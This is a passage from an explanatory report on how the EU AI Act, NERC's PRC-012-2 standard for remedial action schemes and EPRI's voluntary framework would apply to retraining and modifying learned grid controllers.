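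The draft also limits the class to companies that a member state has identified as critical under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. So the same controller could be high-risk at a national transmission operator but not at a small distributor. McCann FitzGerald point out that a critical company does not have to reveal its status to a supplier, because it can require high-risk compliance in the contract.

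### Duties from December 2027

No grid controller has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, so companies should not plan on another extension.

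A controller that enters service before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption applies by type and model, so a company can install more units of an unchanged controller after the deadline. A significant change triggers the full set of duties, including a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change. A state-owned grid company may need legal advice on whether it counts as a public authority.

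Recital 177 of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", the term for a change that requires a new assessment. The meaning of "substantial modification" therefore determines both when an exempt controller loses its exemption and when a controller already under the Act needs another assessment.

The exemption gives companies a reason not to retrain an old controller. Suppose a company installs a controller in November 2027, and new solar farms make its training data obsolete by 2030. Retraining might bring the controller under the Act, while leaving it unchanged would not, even if it had become less safe.

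### What the first assessment involves

For AI in critical infrastructure, Article 43 of the Act lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. Annex VI sets out the procedure. The provider checks that:

- its quality management system complies with the Act;
- the technical documentation shows that the AI system meets the high-risk requirements;
- the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring it in service, match that documentation.

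The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They do not include a numerical failure limit for grid controllers, so the provider would have to choose and justify one, such as the voltage team's 0.1%.

The technical documentation required by Article 11 and Annex IV overlaps heavily with the retraining record in the previous section. It must describe what the system is designed to optimise, the main design choices, the data, and any changes the provider has determined in advance, and it must include dated and signed test reports. It must also describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime, so a provider can't replace the file with a description of only the latest version.

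The European Union requires providers that train models with data to use training, validation and testing datasets of suitable quality. This requirement is awkward to apply to reinforcement learning, which usually has no fixed datasets. A provider could treat the simulator's scenarios as the datasets and document how it drew them, but it is unclear from the requirement's text whether that is enough.

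Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, including those that help identify risks or substantial modifications. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for 10 years after the system enters service. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

Six months of logs is a short record for a grid controller. It covers about 4,380 hours, so a controller that failed in 0.1% of them would have about four logged failures. If it failed only on sunny days with low demand, the winter logs might contain none, and by January the company could legally have deleted the previous June's records. Engineers who want to add operational failures to a regression suite should keep the relevant logs much longer.

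### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the system enters service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a modification, even if the same company keeps using the system.

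Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in service. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Union's 2026 amendments left both provisions unchanged.

The table applies them to three changes to a high-risk voltage controller:

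| Change | What the text settles | What is open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining within stated limits | For a system that continues to learn, changes determined in advance do not count | Whether periodic offline retraining is "continuing to learn", and how narrow the limits must be |
| New reward, not in the original plan | The provider must update the documentation | Whether the change "affects" compliance if the new version passes every test |
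| New class of actions, not in the original plan | A new assessment is necessary if the actions alter the intended purpose or affect compliance | How broadly the provider may define the purpose |

**Planned retraining.** The voltage team freezes each version before testing it, so its controller does not learn while in service. Recital 128 describes systems that continue to learn as automatically adapting how they perform their functions, which sounds more like the daily updates the East China researchers recommended. But the team may not need the exception for such systems. If it described the retraining in the initial assessment, the change was foreseen, and the general definition of substantial modification does not cover it.

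The Act does not specify how detailed such a plan must be. A plan to "retrain when necessary" would cover any retraining without limiting it. A better plan might allow retraining on new demand and weather data once a year, keep the reward and the available actions fixed, and require every version to pass the regression suite and a fresh certification test. It should also state how many test rounds share the error allowance.

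The plan should set limits on test results as well as on training settings. A plan that only capped penalties at four times the original would have allowed the voltage team's second version, which failed its test.

**A new reward.** Revising the reward does not normally alter the controller's purpose, so whether the controller must be assessed again depends on what it means to "affect" compliance. On a strict reading, any change that could alter the controller's accuracy or robustness affects compliance, because the old test results no longer support compliance. On a looser reading, only a change that makes compliance worse would count. Recital 128 favours the strict reading, since it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance.

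The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because showing that compliance has not become worse already requires the provider to test the new version and review its risks, which is most of the work of a new assessment. The strict reading mainly adds the formal steps and removes the temptation to run a small test and conclude that nothing important has changed.

Suppose the voltage controller could adjust only transformers and reactive power, and the engineers now let it curtail solar farms. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, including the conditions of use in its instructions and technical documentation. The new actions probably change that purpose if those documents limit the controller to certain equipment, but may not if they describe its use only as keeping voltages within limits.

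A broad statement of purpose is unlikely to spare the provider a new assessment. Curtailment can upset the balance between generation and demand, and the original risk analysis and human oversight arrangements did not cover it, so adding it would very likely affect compliance. The provider would have a better case for avoiding a new assessment if it had tested curtailment in the first one and planned to switch it on later.

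### Who decides, and what the test misses

Because the provider assesses its own system, it also makes the first decision on whether a change is substantial. Authorities can disagree later, but the provider has an incentive to call a change minor to avoid the cost of a new assessment. A separate test team, like the one in the previous section, would make the decision more credible.

Under Article 25, a grid company that substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk controller becomes the provider of the modified version and takes on the provider's duties. After the European Union's amendments, the original supplier must share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A grid company that plans to retrain a supplier's policy should therefore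 settle access to the simulator and the training code in the contract.

The definition of a substantial modification covers changes to the AI system, not changes to the grid such as a new transmission line. Yet a new line can invalidate a certificate, as the earlier sections showed. The Act addresses such changes less directly, through the provider's continuing duties to manage risks and monitor the system in service. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Until then, a provider could list grid changes as triggers in its own plan.

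### A North American precedent: remedial action schemes

North American grid companies already follow a cycle of review, failure analysis and correction for remedial action schemes. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC use this term for schemes that detect "predetermined System conditions" and automatically take corrective action. For example, two lines might connect a group of power stations to a city, with neither able to carry the full output alone. If one line trips, the scheme reduces generation before the other overloads.

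The standard for remedial action schemes is PRC-012-2, reproduced in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023). NERC's board adopted it in 2016, and the regulator, FERC, approved it in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* phased it in over 36 months. It was still in force in November 2025, when Texas RE (2025), the regional reliability organisation for Texas, gave 1 January 2026 as the date for first performing the standard's five-year evaluation. The standard's legal force varies by jurisdiction. In British Columbia, the utilities regulator, BCUC, had held some of its requirements in abeyance.

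The standard sets these intervals:

| Event | Required response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| New scheme or functional modification | The reliability coordinator reviews it, and the owner resolves any problems before putting it into service | Four months for the review, or an agreed schedule |
| No change | The planning coordinator evaluates the scheme again | At least every five years |
| The scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected | The owner takes part in an analysis | 120 days, or an agreed schedule |
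| Someone identifies a deficiency | The owner takes part in preparing a corrective action plan | Six months |
| No recent functional test | The owner takes part in a test of the scheme | At least every six years, or twelve if its possible impact is limited |

The reliability coordinator oversees a wide area of the grid. NERC gave it the review partly because it can see how schemes interact across that area and partly because it is less likely than the owner to have a conflict of interest. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the provider of a grid controller checks its own work.

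The five-year evaluation applies even if nobody has changed the scheme. The planning coordinator checks whether the scheme still handles the conditions it was designed for and whether it interferes with other schemes or protection systems. For most schemes, the coordinator also checks that the failure of a single component would not cause unacceptable voltages, overloads or instability. This would catch some of the grid changes that the definition of a substantial modification misses, but a grid that is adding solar farms quickly can change a lot in five years.

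After each operation or failure, the analysis covers whether conditions correctly triggered the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it had any harmful side effects. These are good questions for a learned controller too. A policy can respond exactly as trained and still fail to solve the problem, in which case engineers should check the reward or the training scenarios before looking for a software fault.

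### Small changes to a relay and small changes to a policy

PRC-012-2 requires a new review only for a functional modification. Functional modifications include changes to the conditions that a scheme monitors, the actions it takes, its redundancy, its hardware (beyond equivalent replacements), or its logic (beyond correcting existing errors).

NERC gives examples of changes that don't need a review. Replacing an old relay with a modern one is an equivalent replacement if the new relay uses only the same functions. Lowering the flow at which a scheme arms itself from 500 to 450 megawatts doesn't need a review either, if nothing else changes. But if someone connects a new load partway along one of the two lines in the earlier example, the scheme has to monitor three lines. The owner then needs approval, because the scheme's inputs and logic have changed.

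These distinctions work because engineers can tell what a new threshold does. In the 450-megawatt example, the scheme arms earlier but responds in the same way. Retraining a neural network can change its response in thousands of states without changing the inputs, actions or hardware. The standard does not address retraining, but the sensible interpretation is that it changes the scheme's logic and therefore requires a review.

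Applying the exemption for correcting errors to retraining would be risky, as the regression in the voltage team's second version shows. Correcting a hand-written rule can also have side effects, but a reviewer can usually trace which conditions the edited rule covers.

For a modified scheme, the owner summarises the existing functions, and only the proposed changes require review. This saves work when someone adds an input to a relay, but if engineers retrain the whole policy, there may be no unchanged part to leave out of the review.

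The three changes discussed above would then come out as follows, if the controller were a remedial action scheme:

- Planned retraining would probably need a review each time, because the standard has no exception for changes determined in advance.
- A new reward would not itself modify the scheme, since the reward is used only in training. The retrained policy would.
- A new class of actions would clearly be a functional modification.

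At four months per review, a company that waited for each decision before submitting the next version could update its controller three times a year. Daily retraining would be impossible unless the coordinator agreed to a much faster process.

### Could a learned controller be a remedial action scheme?

The definition does not depend on how engineers derive the control rule, so a learned policy that acts after specified outages could plausibly qualify. A policy that adjusts voltage every five minutes based on current observations is a poorer fit, because it does not wait for predetermined conditions. The French NAZA controllers are harder to classify, since they run every 15 seconds but mostly intervene when a line approaches its limit.

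Even where the definition fits, some requirements would need adapting. The owner must submit the detection logic and the settings that control the scheme. For a neural network, those settings could be thousands of weights, which a reviewer can't assess by reading. The coordinator can request more information, and would probably need test results, the operating domain and access to a simulator.

The rule on analysing every operation is also workable only if operations are rare. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 34,560 decisions in the 120 days allowed for a single analysis. Engineers would have to define which events count, such as violations, actions that a runtime check replaced, and cases where the fallback took over. The functional test cannot replace this analysis because it checks that the scheme and its components work, but not how the policy responds across its operating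 domain.

The standard's limited-impact classification could suit learned controllers well. A coordinator may apply it to a scheme if neither the scheme's failure nor its accidental operation could contribute to a cascade, voltage collapse or similar instability. This depends on the worst the scheme could do, which engineers can sometimes bound without understanding the policy. If a controller can only curtail a few small solar farms, for example, they could test the loss of all of them at once and, separately, the controller doing nothing.

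That result could still hold after retraining if the available actions and the grid stayed the same. However, the engineers would also have to consider harmful sequences of actions, such as repeatedly switching the solar farms off and on. A limited-impact scheme is exempt from some requirements on component failures, but its owner still needs approval for functional modifications. A low-impact controller can also perform poorly, for example by leaving every overload in place.

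### EPRI's voluntary framework

SAFERai.power, the EPRI initiative introduced in the first section, is voluntary and does not replace either set of rules. It is meant to translate the AI Act, NERC's cybersecurity standards and general AI risk frameworks into evidence that electricity companies can use.

It usefully separates the supplier's evidence from the grid company's. The supplier documents the product version, its intended purpose, its limitations and its validation. The grid company documents local permissions, connections to other systems, staff training, monitoring and incident response. A new control policy would change the supplier's evidence, while permission to operate more equipment would change the grid company's. Either change could make the combined system unsafe, even if the other party's evidence were still accurate.

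EPRI also plans to distinguish advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use, with stronger safeguards as a system gains authority. A planned registry would record each system's permissions, degree of autonomy, approval status and the changes that should trigger a review. Under these plans, moving a system from giving advice to issuing commands could become a formal reason to reassess it, which the AI Act's draft guidelines only imply.

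Besides PJM and NERC, the founding members that T&D World lists include the grid operator MISO, large utilities such as Duke Energy and Southern Company, and the technology companies Microsoft and NVIDIA. NERC's participation does not make the framework a reliability standard. None of the listed members is a European grid operator. Members pay between $15,000 and $40,000 a year, depending on their size, and each contributes about 80 hours of expert time. EPRI states that paying a larger fee does not give a member more influence.

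The framework's first six months are for designing the risk file and risk classification, and the next six are for test protocols and pilot evaluations. EPRI has not yet published thresholds for when a retrained controller must pass its tests again. If the schedule runs from the August 2026 launch, version 1.0 will appear between about September 2027 and February 2028, around the time the AI Act's duties begin to apply.
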